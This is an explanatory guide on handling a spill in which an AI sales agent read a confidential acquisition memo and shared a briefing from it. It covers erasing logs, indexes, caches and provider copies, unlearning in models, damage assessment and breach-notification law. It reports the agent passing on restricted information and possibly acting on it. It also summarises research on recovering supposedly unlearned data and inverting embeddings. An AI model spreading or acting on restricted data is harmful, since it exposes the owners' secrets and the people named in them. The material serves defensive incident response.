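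None of this helps much if the log is in the cloud, because the company has no physical access to the drive and can't shred it. According to BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, Revision 2 treats cryptographic erase as the only viable method for virtual storage. The company destroys the key needed to read the data and leaves the encrypted data in place.

NIST's definition of cryptographic erase has become broader in a way that suits agents. An older definition in its glossary entry *CE* refers to the encryption key for the storage medium, while the Revision 2 definition covers "one or more keys" that protect the target data. A company can therefore encrypt different parts of the same log with different keys and destroy only the key it needs to.

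BitRaser's summary gives several conditions for relying on this method:

- The encryption must provide at least 128 bits of security, which means an attacker would have to try about 2¹²⁸ possibilities.
- All the sensitive data must have been encrypted. If the log contained readable text, encrypting it after the spill doesn't deal with the old copies.
- The company must destroy every key that could unlock the data, including any key that protects another key.
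- Copies of the key in a backup, or with an outside party, may make the method unsuitable.

The last condition is awkward for companies that keep their keys with a cloud provider. Revision 2 clarifies when keys managed elsewhere may be acceptable, so these companies aren't necessarily barred from using the method. They should find out beforehand how the provider backs up keys and how long it waits before deleting one.

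Future computers may also break today's encryption. Connolly mentions quantum computing as one reason for caution with information that must stay secret for a long time. This matters little for the acquisition plan, which may be public within months. For a secret that must last for decades, the company should delete the encrypted text as well as the key.

### Checking the operation and checking the result

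Revision 2 distinguishes verification, which confirms that the sanitisation operation finished successfully, from validation, which is a decision about whether the operation dealt with the target data well enough.

Suppose an engineer deletes the session from the main log store and the software returns "success". That verifies the deletion, but if a separate error-tracking program still has a copy, the clean-up should fail validation because it covered too little. BitRaser gives a similar example for hardware, in which overwriting a solid-state drive leaves a lot of data in its spare storage.

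The guidance doesn't require extensive sampling of what remains after a clear or purge, unless the organisation's own rules do. This is sensible for a drive with a reliable built-in erase command, but less reassuring for an agent's logs, because the usual problem is a second copy that the command didn't erase.

Each sanitised medium also gets a certificate listing its serial number, the tool, the method and the people who checked the work. For an agent, the certificate could list the log's name, the session identifier, the range of turns, the identifier of any destroyed key, and where the company searched for other copies. It should leave out the memo's title.

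### Restricting, redacting or deleting a log

Turns 1 to 30 of the log are clean, and engineers may need them for ordinary maintenance. The company has to restrict, redact or delete the result at turn 31 and all later entries.

The quickest remedy is to restrict the later entries. An administrator relabels them as acquisition material and moves them to storage that only the nine and the approved responders can open. This preserves the evidence and works even if the text has been reworded, because nobody has to identify the sensitive passages. But the memo still exists, and a mistake in the storage permissions could expose it again.

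Redaction lets more people use the log. Software can find the file server's result by its identifier and replace it with a note that the text is restricted, so nobody has to read the result. The later requests are harder to redact, because each contains the memo in the middle of other material, and the agent's own outputs may reword it. The safest redacted version keeps the times, identifiers and recipients but removes all text, starting with the result at turn 31.

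Deletion protects best against later exposure, but it also removes evidence. If the owner later asks exactly what the briefing revealed, or a salesperson disputes having received it, the company may have no answer. Deletion also has to reach every copy. If the company makes nightly backups and keeps them for 30 days, an entry written before anyone noticed the spill could be in 30 backups as well as the main store.

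The company can use all three in turn. It restricts access to the entries as soon as the spill is declared, produces a redacted version for engineers, and deletes the original text when the owner, the security officer and the lawyer agree that nobody needs it. In the sales spill, the administrators kept the affected data out of Tuesday night's backup, so they have fewer copies to find.

### Evidence, audits and legal holds

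Sometimes the company can't delete spilled data because of a legal hold, an instruction to preserve material that may be relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. For example, an employee who lost money because of the leaked plan might sue, or a regulator might investigate trading in the target company's shares. If the engineer then deletes the log, the company may face a more serious problem than the original spill.

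During a legal hold, the lawyer can usually approve one complete copy of the memo in restricted storage and let the engineers delete the rest. The copy needs a record of who made it and who has opened it, and the hold needs a review date so that the copy isn't kept long after the dispute ends.

Audit rules may not require the company to keep the message text. If a rule only requires a record of which account opened which file and where the result went, a log without the text could be enough. This is another reason to store the index separately from the text, which the company would need to do for tracing anyway. If a rule requires the full text, the company has to restrict access to it until the retention period ends.

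When a log uses chained fingerprints to reveal tampering, deleting or editing one entry makes every later check fail. A genuine clean-up would then look the same as an attempt to hide evidence.

The company can avoid this by encrypting the text before calculating the fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, index fields of entry n, H(encrypted text of entry n))

Once the company destroys the encryption key, nobody can read the text, but the encrypted version is unchanged, so the whole chain of hashes still passes its checks. The company can also delete the encrypted version, provided it keeps that version's hash. An outsider can't test guesses about the target company's name against the hash without the key.

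A new entry at the end of the log should record which key was destroyed, when, and who authorised it, so that an auditor can tell an approved erasure from a missing record. The company must have this system in place before the spill, because otherwise the existing chain will have been calculated from readable text. In that case, the company would have to keep the original log in restricted storage, or close the old chain with a signed explanation and start another.

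### One key per compartment

The company can encrypt log text with a separate key for each compartment. When the acquisition ends and nobody needs its records, the owner can erase them all by destroying the key for the acquisition compartment. This takes moments, however many servers and backups hold the encrypted text. Without a separate key, engineers would have to find and delete each copy.

After a spill, though, destroying the compartment's key would also erase the legitimate logs of agents the nine had used. It might not erase the spilled text, because the sales agent had no acquisition label and ordinary logging software would have encrypted its entries with the sales team's key.

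Giving each session a separate key for each compartment solves the first problem. The compartment's main key encrypts these session keys, and the company can destroy one session's key without affecting the others. The keys take up little storage, since 10,000 sessions a month with one 32-byte key each would need only about 320 kilobytes.

Missing labels are harder to deal with. If the software tracks labels as the agent reads, it can switch to the acquisition key at turn 31 and use it for everything the agent writes afterwards. Without that tracking, the company can still destroy the key for the whole sales session, but it also loses the first 30 turns, which is usually a small loss.

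Key backups need as much attention as the log. If the company destroys a session's key but last week's backup still contains an encrypted copy, anyone with that backup and the compartment's main key can recover the session. The company should back up its keys separately and keep those backups for only a few days. The session isn't fully erased until the last backup containing its key has expired.

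The linked keys that Ameur and colleagues tested for agent memory use the same principle and also cover material derived from a message. Neither method can erase readable copies elsewhere, such as log text that an engineer pasted into a support ticket.

### Why an embedding counts as a copy

Deleting the turn-33 summary but leaving its embedding in the index is a mistake, because an embedding can reveal the text it came from, even though it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a method that repeatedly guesses a passage, computes the guess's embedding and corrects the guess to bring its embedding closer to the original. The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

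A sentence giving the target and the price would fit into 32 tokens. Longer passages are harder to reconstruct, but an outsider who suspects a particular target may be able to check the guess without reconstructing the text, by computing embeddings for "we are buying company A" and "we are buying company B" and seeing which is closer to the stored one. The owner should therefore treat the embedding as restricted for as long as the summary would be.

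Deleting an index entry may only hide it. Many search programs mark an entry as deleted and remove it later, when they reorganise their files. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes memory software that immediately blocklists a deleted item's identifier, so that searches stop returning it. The software also deletes the item's embedding, but it rebuilds the index only after more than 100 items have joined the blocklist. That schedule makes sense for routine deletions, but after a spill the company should rebuild the index straight away.

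Wang and colleagues also compared ways of cleaning the memory of a medical question-answering agent. The agent answered 88.3% of the related questions correctly after they deleted the target entries, 82.7% after they rebuilt the index, and 72.0% after they reconstructed the whole memory from the entries they wanted to keep. This order fits the idea that an old index can preserve traces of deleted entries. But the percentages are a poor measure of leakage, because the model could answer about 85% of questions from this exam without any memory.

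Shared items need a stricter rule than this system's. Its formal definition requires removing everything derived from a deleted memory, but its procedure keeps some shared items if other memories also support them. That may be fine for a patient's general medical history, but it would keep the sales agents' midday digest because twelve of its sources were harmless. The company has to remove the old digest's text and embedding, then index the clean version.

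A company that built the index from its own documents can delete the whole index and rebuild it. This takes computing time, but the company doesn't have to rely on the program's delete command. Before rebuilding, the engineer has to remove the briefing and the summary from the sources, or the software will index them again. The engineer also has to delete old copies of the index, including any that the program keeps for crash recovery.

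### Caches inside the company

Cached computation usually disappears quickly, so it needs little cleaning. If the company runs the model on its own machines, the engineer can empty the cache and restart the program that serves the model. Restarting matters because an "empty cache" command may only mark the space as available.

Some operators also save cached computation to disk so that they can resume a long context the next day. The company should treat those files like the log. It can encrypt them from the start and erase them by destroying the key, or delete them now and sanitise the drive before it leaves the company. As in a running session, deleting only the memo's part isn't enough.

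Ordinary software caches are also worth checking. A chat program may keep the briefing on 41 laptops, and a web page may keep a preview of it. An administrator can force the programs to refresh, but a laptop that is switched off will keep its copy until it reconnects.

### What the model provider keeps

The provider's copies are outside the company's control. What happens to them depends on the provider's standard terms, the features the company used, and any special terms it negotiated.

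In 2025, OpenAI's standard API terms allowed it to keep requests and replies for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Anthropic deleted most commercial requests within 30 days, but if its safety systems flagged material, it could keep that material for up to two years. Google kept Gemini API prompts for 55 days to detect abuse. Providers revise these periods, so the security officer should use the terms in force on the day of the spill.

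If the company plans to announce the acquisition in three months, any of the shorter retention periods would end before then, and the owner might accept the remaining risk. That risk would be harder to accept if the announcement were years away, or if a safety system had flagged one of the requests.

Some customers can get "zero data retention", under which the provider doesn't keep requests after answering them. This often doesn't cover features that need storage, such as uploaded files and saved conversations, and files may stay on the provider's servers until the customer deletes them. If the agent had uploaded the memo at turn 31 instead of placing its text in the request, the company would have to find and delete that file separately.

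Provider caches are usually short-lived. Anthropic's standard cache in 2025 lasted five minutes after its last use, and customers could pay to extend that to an hour. Under either setting, a cache last used at 10:19 would have expired well before the salesperson asked about the briefing at 13:40. Some providers offer longer caches, so the engineer should check which setting the agent used.

Consumer accounts are riskier. In 2025, Anthropic began keeping chats for up to five years if consumers allowed it to use them to train models. If one of the 41 salespeople pasted the briefing into a personal account, the company has no control over that copy under its contract, so the employee has to delete the chat and check the training setting.

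### When a court stops deletion

A court order can also extend a retention period. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output records that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other news organisations, whose lawyers wanted evidence of how ChatGPT had used their articles.

The order covered chats that users had deleted and records that would have expired after 30 days. It applied to consumer accounts and ordinary API customers, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to keep new records ended on 26 September 2025, but it kept some of the records it had already saved.

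A company in this position could have done everything correctly and still not have got its data deleted. It had no part in the lawsuit and no say over the order. Zero data retention was the best protection, because a court can't order a provider to preserve a record that the provider never stores. (A court could order it to start storing records, which is one reason to ask for prompt notice in the contract.)

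After a spill, the security officer should send the provider the request identifiers and ask it to delete those requests early. The officer should also ask whether any legal hold covers them, whether staff have read them, and when the backups will expire. A written answer is useful but weak proof of deletion. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that an outside party's acknowledgement doesn't verify that the information is gone. The incident record should describe such a deletion as "confirmed by the provider", not "checked".

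### Discarding an adapter

In the sales spill, the administrators stopped the export of training data on Tuesday afternoon. Suppose nobody had noticed the spill for three months, and the company had trained a model on its sales agents' logs. If the export contained every request in full, the memo could have appeared nine or ten times in the training data. Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a passage.

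The easiest case is an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the company trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Together, the two answer sales questions better than the original model alone. If only the adapter was trained on the spilled log, the company can stop using it, delete its files and train another from clean logs.

Deleting the adapter works only if it stayed separate from the main model. Engineers sometimes merge the two to make the model run faster, and every copy of the merged model must then also be deleted. Somebody may also have used the adapted model to write training examples for another model. Those examples are derived copies, so the provenance graph has to include models as well as messages.

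Training separate adapters for different teams limits how much work the company can lose. It also keeps acquisition logs out of the sales adapter in normal use. Some early research on unlearning similarly divided the training data into parts, so that a deletion affected only the part of the model trained on that data.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

If the company changed the main model, it can return to a checkpoint saved before the spilled log entered training. It then clears the training data of the log and everything derived from it, and retrains from that point. This is similar to replaying an agent's session but can take far longer.

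How much training the company has to repeat depends on when training first used the log. If that was at step 8,000 of 10,000, the company has to repeat about 2,000 steps. If the software shuffled the data and used the log at step 40, the company has to repeat nearly everything. It therefore needs to keep some early checkpoints and a record of which data went into each step.

Xu and colleagues' formal standard for exact unlearning requires the cleaned model to follow the same probability distribution as a model trained without the removed data. The standard compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two models trained on the same data can differ. Giving the same answers to a list of test questions isn't enough to meet it.

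Retraining from a clean checkpoint can meet this standard if the company has found all the affected data and hasn't changed anything else because of it. Finding the data is the weak point, because a convenient list of files to forget may leave out other records from which the model learned the same fact, such as the four customer quotes written with the help of the summary.

### Adjusting the model to forget

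Retraining a large model can be so expensive that a company looks for a way to alter the existing one. This is approximate unlearning. Xu and colleagues describe most such methods as trying to minimise a sum of this kind:

total = λ_f × forgetting loss + λ_r × loss on data to keep + γ × distance from the original model

The first term pushes the model away from the unwanted information. In the simplest version, it rewards the model for making worse predictions about the unwanted text. The second term preserves the model's performance on everything else, and the optional third limits how much the model changes. The three weights set the balance between the terms.

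Wang and colleagues use a different forgetting term. They train the model to answer like a randomly initialised model, which hasn't learned anything, when it is given the material to forget. They aim to make the trained model uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

It is hard to make a model forget specific material without harming its other abilities. In tests on one medical exam, a model trained with a low weight on forgetting still answered 86% of the questions it was meant to forget correctly. A high weight reduced this to 64%, but accuracy on new questions fell to 66%, compared with 90% at the best setting. With a competing method on another set of questions, accuracy on other medical tests dropped to 41.7%. A company that tried to remove one memo this way could make the model worse at its ordinary work.

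Even after a successful result, the information may still be in the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish removing information from suppressing it, where the model stops giving an answer that can still be recovered. A model's refusal to discuss the acquisition therefore does not prove that the information has been removed.

Two earlier studies show how unlearned information can come back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on the rest. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) shows that information can also return without retraining, through quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Models that retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge after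 unlearning had 83% of it once the researchers reduced them to 4-bit precision.

The second result is especially worrying for companies because they routinely quantise models before deploying them. An engineer could test the full model, find no trace of the plan, and then deploy a quantised version that reveals it. The unlearning probably changed the model's weights only slightly, and the rounding in quantisation then erased those changes.

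Both studies used older models and methods. Newer techniques may resist these attacks, but a survey by Xu and colleagues, covering research up to 25 August 2026, found that tests of a model alone still can't establish that data has been removed across its external memory and later updates. For the acquisition memo, the company should discard the adapter or go back to a checkpoint. Approximate unlearning is a reasonable extra precaution while a replacement is being trained.

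### When memory and model contaminate each other

When an agent has both a long-term memory and a company-trained model, information cleaned from either one can return from the other. Wang and colleagues call this backflow.

In the first case, the company removes the acquisition plan from the model but leaves the turn-33 summary in memory. An agent retrieves the summary and writes about it, which creates a new log, and the model learns the plan again in the next round of training. In the second case, the company cleans the memory but keeps the contaminated model. A salesperson asks about contracts in the region, the model produces part of the plan, and the agent saves its answer as a new memory.

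The method cleans the memory before the model, so that retraining doesn't draw on contaminated memories. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter medical model that had to forget 100 exam questions. The last column shows how well an attacker could tell which questions had been in the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect identification.

| What the researchers cleaned | Correct on questions to forget | Correct on new questions | Attacker's score |
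|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Model only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Memory and model | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both gave the best results, but most of the improvement came from cleaning the model. The extra 1.3 percentage points of forgetting are too small a gain to show much. The fall in the attacker's score is better evidence that the second clean-up helped.

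The exam questions also make these figures hard to apply to a business secret. A medical model can work out many of the answers from general knowledge, so 73% doesn't mean it leaked 73% of the forgotten material. A model that had never seen those questions would probably have done about as well on them as on new ones. The cleaned model did much worse on them, which suggests that the method left an unusual gap in its knowledge. In the acquisition case, a model that became unusually vague about one company could draw attention to it.

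Wang and colleagues demonstrate backflow itself in a diagnostic case study, so how often it happens in working agents is unknown, but guarding against it takes little effort. The company should stop training on agent logs as soon as it declares the spill, clean the memory and indexes, replace the model, and only then let the agents write to memory again. Agents that share a memory with other teams need the same treatment, because the method may miss information that passes between agents through a shared store.

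### What to do with each store

The table assumes that the company has already contained the spill and traced the affected copies.

| Store | Method | Proof available | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log needed as evidence | Move one copy to restricted storage and delete the others | Permissions, access record and date of the next review | An approved reader or a permission error exposes the copy |
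| Encrypted log that nobody needs | Destroy the session's key, then delete the text if the secret is long-lived | Record of the key's destruction, and an unbroken fingerprint chain | A copy of the key in a backup, or readable text exported earlier |
| Unencrypted log that nobody needs | Delete every copy, and sanitise the drives before they leave the company | Deletion records and certificates for the drives | Backups, spare storage on a drive, or another program's copy |
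| Search index | Remove the sources, delete the index and rebuild it | Build record listing the sources used | An old index file, or a derived text that nobody identified |
| Cache on the company's machines | Empty it, restart the program and erase any files on disk | Restart record and file deletion records | A saved cache on another server |
| Provider's cache and records | Request early deletion, or wait for the retention period to end | Contract terms and the provider's written confirmation | Legal holds, flagged requests, backups and separately stored files |
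| Separate adapter | Delete it and train another from clean logs | List of training data and a record of where the adapter ran | A merged copy, or another model trained on its output |
| Main model | Return to a clean checkpoint and train again | Checkpoint date and a record of the data used at each step | A source of the same information left in the training data |
| Model too costly to replace at once | Approximate unlearning, with restricted access until a replacement is ready | Test results for the exact version in use | The information returns after further training, quantisation or a new way of asking |

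## Assessing the damage and telling those affected

Cleaning every store doesn't change what the sales staff have read, so the company still has to judge how much harm the briefing has done or may do, and whom to tell. This judgement, called a damage assessment, assumes that someone may now know the exposed information, even without proof that anyone has used it.

### What a government damage assessment covers

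In Instruction 1001, the Committee on National Security Systems separates the damage assessment from two tasks that people easily confuse with it.

| Task | Main question | Who does it | In the sales spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal inquiry | What happened, and why? | A team that includes the owner, security staff and the response centre | Why could a sales agent open the memo? |
| Risk assessment | What could still go wrong, and what should change? | The owner and the head of the agency where the spill happened | Which other agents have accounts like this one? |
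| Damage assessment | What harm has the disclosure done, or could it do? | The agency that classified the information | Could a competitor now make a rival bid? |

Once the inquiry establishes how far the information spread, the owner receives a final report with recommended corrections. Officials must then determine the extent of the damage if the inquiry found a loss, a possible compromise or an unauthorised disclosure. If the disclosure affects intelligence work, the head of the agency must request a comprehensive assessment. DISA adds subject matter experts, and security officials where appropriate, to the people who carry it out.

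The duty to measure damage comes from 32 CFR 2001.48, a regulation that implements the Obama administration's Executive Order 13526. Section 5.5 of the order itself deals mainly with sanctions and corrective action. The regulation, as published on FindLaw, requires agency heads to have procedures for an inquiry that establishes the degree of damage and leads to corrections. Agencies must also report certain violations to the Information Security Oversight Office, including those that involve large amounts of classified information, that may attract significant public attention, or that reveal a potential systemic weakness. A company could use the same criteria to decide which spills to report to its board. The over-broad service account would qualify as a systemic weakness if other agents have similar accounts.

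The most detailed rules are in the Director of National Intelligence's *Damage Assessments*, a 2014 directive also known as ICD 732. It requires an assessment of any actual or suspected disclosure that may harm national security. If the information came from one intelligence agency and affects no other, the head of that agency conducts the assessment. Otherwise the affected agencies do it together. Assessors must have access to any compartment involved, so a company's owner may have to admit an assessor to the acquisition compartment.

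The directive lists ten things an assessment must contain, including what the disclosure exposed, how long it lasted, how long the affected programme will run, and how likely the information is to spread further. People had almost four hours to read the briefing before the administrator hid it, so an assessment can be necessary even after a perfect clean-up.

A full assessment takes time, but the directive also describes a quicker equity review, which lists what may be lost, who originated it and which activities it could affect, without analysis or recommendations. The acquisition's owner could write one on Tuesday afternoon and use it to decide what is urgent.

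Some spills need no more than a preliminary report. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's rules, the security officer who receives that report can conclude that no compromise occurred, or that one occurred but couldn't reasonably be expected to cause damage. A company needs the same option, or its data owners will spend their time assessing harmless mistakes.

### How the estimate changed in the Afghan data case

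An estimate of damage can change a great deal, as the UK Ministry of Defence discovered. In February 2022, an official sent a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government. According to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of a parliamentary inquiry, the file appeared to cover about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because of their work with British forces, but its hidden data covered more than 18,500 applications.

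The ministry learned of the spill on 14 August 2023, when an anonymous Facebook user posted details of ten people. It feared that the Taliban would use the file to find and kill applicants. On 1 September, the High Court banned any disclosure of the spill and of the ban itself. The government then set up a secret relocation scheme for some of the people affected. The ministry put the scheme's cost at about £850 million for 7,355 people, although the National Audit Office lacked the evidence to be confident in that figure.

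The estimate of harm changed in June 2025 with *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025). Paul Rimmer, a retired official and former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, assessed the "net additional risk", meaning the danger that the file added to what people already faced. He noted that the Taliban had inherited the former government's payroll, medical and biometric records. Neighbours also usually knew who had worked for that government or for foreign forces. He called the human rights situation dire, but thought the Taliban were unlikely to target someone merely for appearing in the file.

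The government closed the relocation scheme, and the court lifted its ban on 15 July 2025. In the judgment that ended the ban, *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, Chamberlain (2025) attributes the change in the estimate partly to the passage of time and partly to new information-gathering. Time can't be the whole explanation, because some of Rimmer's evidence about the records the Taliban had inherited was published in 2021, two years before the ministry discovered the spill.

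The second estimate has weaknesses too. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Rimmer said that only one of his sources had described a deliberate campaign of retribution, and that he couldn't corroborate the details. But he was working under the secrecy order, and some of his interviewees didn't know about the spill, so he couldn't question them freely about it. He also didn't assess groups such as drivers and mechanics separately. The average risk could be low even if the risk was much higher for people the Taliban had no other record of.

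When the committee's chair asked Rimmer to define "unlikely", he said he had used the word in its ordinary sense. The chair then asked whether it meant a risk of 25% to 35%, and Rimmer replied that he had deliberately not given a percentage. The size of the risk matters when the possible harm is death, because few people would accept a one-in-four chance of dying. According to AfghanEvac, the committee found the review coherent and independent, but heard more contrary evidence than Rimmer had and declined to treat the review as conclusive. The committee's report didn't settle whether the Taliban had used the file, so the first estimate may have been closer to the truth for some applicants.

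Chamberlain warned in 2024 about building one uncertain assessment on another. If harm requires three things to happen, and each has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is only about 34%. If a report describes each step as "likely", readers may think the harm is likely too.

Chamberlain concluded in 2024 that secrecy was probably protecting the people the government planned to relocate, but was likely to be harming the larger group it did not plan to relocate, because nobody could warn them. The Court of Appeal disagreed and kept the ban, partly because it thought the Taliban would be virtually certain to obtain the file if the ban were lifted. Rimmer later suggested that the ban and the special scheme might have made the file look more valuable than it was.

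A minister told the UK Parliament in May 2026 that the review had "established a different risk appetite for us". Risk appetite is how much risk someone is willing to accept. Rimmer estimated the risk, and ministers decided whether to accept it. A company should record the two judgements separately, so that a later reader can tell whether the facts changed or only its willingness to accept the risk.

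### Working through the sales spill

The acquisition's owner should lead the company's assessment, helped by the security officer and somebody who knows the sales region. One member should have had no part in the clean-up, since the people who did it may want to believe that it worked. They can proceed in six steps:

1. List each exposed fact, what it is worth and how long it will stay sensitive.
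2. Establish who could have reached it.
3. Establish who did.
4. Work out what those people could infer.
5. Change whatever can still be changed.
6. Estimate the harm that remains, and set a date to look again.

Facts from the same document can lose their value at very different times. The table uses invented details for the memo.

| Exposed fact | Where it went | How long it stays sensitive | What the company can change |
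|---|---|---|---|
| Password for the online store of deal documents | The agent's context and the model provider | Until the company changes it | The password, within minutes |
| Target's name and the price | The same places, the agents' memory, and the session that wrote four quotes | Until the announcement, planned in three months | The timing, at some cost |
| Advice to avoid long contracts in one region | The sales channel | Until the announcement | The advice, if the owner approves a replacement |
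| Names of employees who may lose their jobs | The agent's context and the model provider | Beyond the announcement | Very little |

Sixty people could read the post, and a detailed record shows that 22 of them opened the full text. The chat service's first record counted 41 because it included anyone whose screen had shown the first two lines, which gave only a title and the region. One of the 22 forwarded the post to an outside distributor who sells the company's products in the region.

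Assessors should use 22 as the likely number of readers and keep 60 as the upper limit. A phone notification may have shown someone more of the text without leaving a record, and a reader may have described the post to a colleague.

To find out what readers could infer, one of the nine compares the briefing with public information and writes down what an experienced salesperson might conclude. At least one reader had already guessed that a purchase was planned, because the finance director received a question about it at 13:40. If only three companies in the region are plausible targets, a random guess has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the distributor, which knows the region, would probably do better.

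The remaining harm is hard to put a number on, but the owner often needs only to know whether it is large enough to justify a particular response. Suppose a rival bid would add $4 million to the price, and the owner puts the chance that the spill leads to one at between 2% and 10%. The expected cost is then between $80,000 and $400,000. Announcing the deal six weeks early would cost $150,000 and halve the chance of a rival bid. If p is that chance, the early announcement is worthwhile only if:

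0.5 × p × $4,000,000 > $150,000

This is true when p is above 7.5%, so the owner only has to judge whether p is above or below that figure. If the distributor promptly confirms in writing that they deleted the message and told nobody, the owner may reasonably keep the original date. If the distributor doesn't reply by Friday, the case for moving the date is stronger.

Rimmer's idea of additional risk also helps here. If the trade press has speculated about this purchase for weeks, the briefing does less additional harm than it would if the purchase had been a well-kept secret. But whoever caused the spill has a reason to claim that everyone already knew, so the owner should ask for evidence of who knew what.

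The owner should revisit the estimate every week until the announcement, and whenever new information turns up. In the Afghan case, the committee thought a reassessment like Rimmer's should have happened much sooner.

### Does an agent count as a reader?

If the sales agent had read the memo but never posted the briefing, turn 31 would still be a spill under the federal control IR-9, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it. It wouldn't be a compromise under the DoD manual, because no person would have seen the memo.

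There is a good case for leaving software out when counting who has seen the spilled data. An agent can't trade shares on what it reads or take a secret to a new employer, and an engineer can erase its state, which isn't possible with a person's memory. Companies also let backup programs and virus scanners process restricted files every day without treating it as a disclosure. Data owners who received a report each time would soon start ignoring the reports.

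But an agent, unlike a virus scanner, can explain the acquisition to anyone who asks. It may also act on what it has read without saying so, as the 11:20 session may have done when it wrote quotes for four customers. If another company hosts the model, the memo's text also reaches that company's computers, where some of its employees may be able to read it.

The second argument is stronger, because the harm from an agent's reading comes from the people who may learn the information through it. The assessment should therefore list the agent as a reader at the start, and remove it only when the evidence rules out each of these routes:

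- It wrote something after reading the memo that an unauthorised person received.
- It saved something that another session or agent could load.
- It took an action, such as cancelling a meeting, from which somebody could infer the secret.
- The model provider received the text, and its staff can read it or a legal hold may preserve it.
- The company or the provider may use the text to train a model.

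If none of these happened, the company can record that only software processed the spilled data, tell the owner and stop there. If the company can't rule one out from the logs, the spill remains a possible disclosure. It becomes an actual disclosure once an unauthorised person has learned the information.

Who stays on the list of possible readers can depend on a single turn. The file server returned the memo at turn 31, but the software didn't send its text to the model until turn 32. If an engineer had suspended the agent between those turns and cleaned its state and logs, the provider would never have received the memo and the agent would come off the list. If the engineer had suspended it one turn later, the provider's place on the list would depend on its contract. With zero data retention and no human access, the owner could reasonably treat the provider as cleared. With 30-day retention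 and staff who can read flagged requests, the provider stays on the list as a possible, though probably unlikely, reader.

### Talking to the people who saw it

An optional addition to IR-9 requires controls for people exposed to information they weren't authorised to see, but each organisation chooses its own. For the sales spill, the most useful control is a short conversation with each of the 22 readers. The security officer reminds them of the notice in the channel and adds that they shouldn't use or discuss what they read. The officer then asks whether they copied or forwarded the message or told anyone about it, and which devices they read it on.

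Like the notice, the questions shouldn't mention an acquisition, and everyone should get the same ones. A reader would learn more from "did you realise which company we are buying?" than from the briefing.

Employees' contracts usually contain a confidentiality agreement already, so a new one adds little for most of them. A signed note of the conversation is still useful because it reminds the reader of the duty and gives the company a record. A written agreement matters much more for the distributor, who may have no such duty. If a salesperson has clearly worked out the plan, the owner may do best to admit that person to the compartment, so that they know exactly what to keep confidential and the reader list stays accurate.

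The company should promise in advance not to punish anyone who promptly reports having read, copied or forwarded spilled material. If the salesperson forwarded the material by pasting it into a private email, they may be the only person who can tell the officer about the distributor. US government practice is more punitive. DISA warns that people involved in a spill can face serious sanctions, including criminal prosecution, and the executive order's sanctions cover negligent as well as deliberate disclosures. That approach may suit trained officials who have accepted the rules, but the salesperson received an ordinary-looking message from the company's own agent.

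The promise of no punishment shouldn't protect someone who buys the target's shares or hides a copy after the warning, or a manager who approved the over-broad account and ignored complaints about it. The Defence Committee, quoted in EIN's *Defence Committee examines Afghan data breach*, called the Afghan spill "a foreseeable systemic failure" and blamed unsuitable tools, weak procedures and insufficient training. AfghanEvac reports 18 further data incidents in the ministry's resettlement team by the end of November 2023, which suggests that disciplining the official who sent the spreadsheet would have fixed very little. But the committee also wanted to know which senior official had been responsible for data protection, and a no-punishment rule shouldn't stop anyone from asking that.

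### When the law requires a notice

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if the spill involves personal data, such as the names of employees who may lose their jobs. It defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to it. The disclosure can be accidental, and the unauthorised reader can be a colleague. An exposure like the one at Meta, where staff could open user data for almost two hours, could therefore qualify even if no data left the company.

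The company must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It needn't do so if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the company must generally also tell the people concerned. It must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense (2009) similarly required an evaluation of the risk of harm to decide whether to notify people.

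Weekends count towards the 72 hours. European regulators treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, which leaves time for a brief check. In the example, the officer suspected a spill at 13:40 on Tuesday and the owner confirmed it at 14:45. The cautious deadline is 13:40 on Friday, counting from the first suspicion. The company can send what it knows by then and add the rest later, so it shouldn't wait for a finished damage assessment.

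Whether the company must notify anyone about the sales spill depends on where the names went. As described, they reached only the agent and the model provider. If the provider's contract restricts how it uses the text, the risk to those employees may be low enough that the company only has to record the spill internally. If 60 colleagues had learned from the briefing who was about to lose their job, the company would probably have to notify the regulator, and might have to tell the employees too. Health details in the same post would make that much more likely.

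In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice only for high-risk breaches. The company's lawyer should check which version is in force.

A business secret that contains no personal data falls outside the GDPR, but other duties may apply. The company has probably signed a confidentiality agreement with the target that requires it to report a disclosure. If either company has shares listed in the European Union, market rules may require an early announcement once the plan is no longer confidential. The US regulation on FindLaw is a sensible model for what to tell the target. It requires an agency to inform another government of findings that affect that government's information, but the agency normally doesn't describe the security weaknesses behind the spill.

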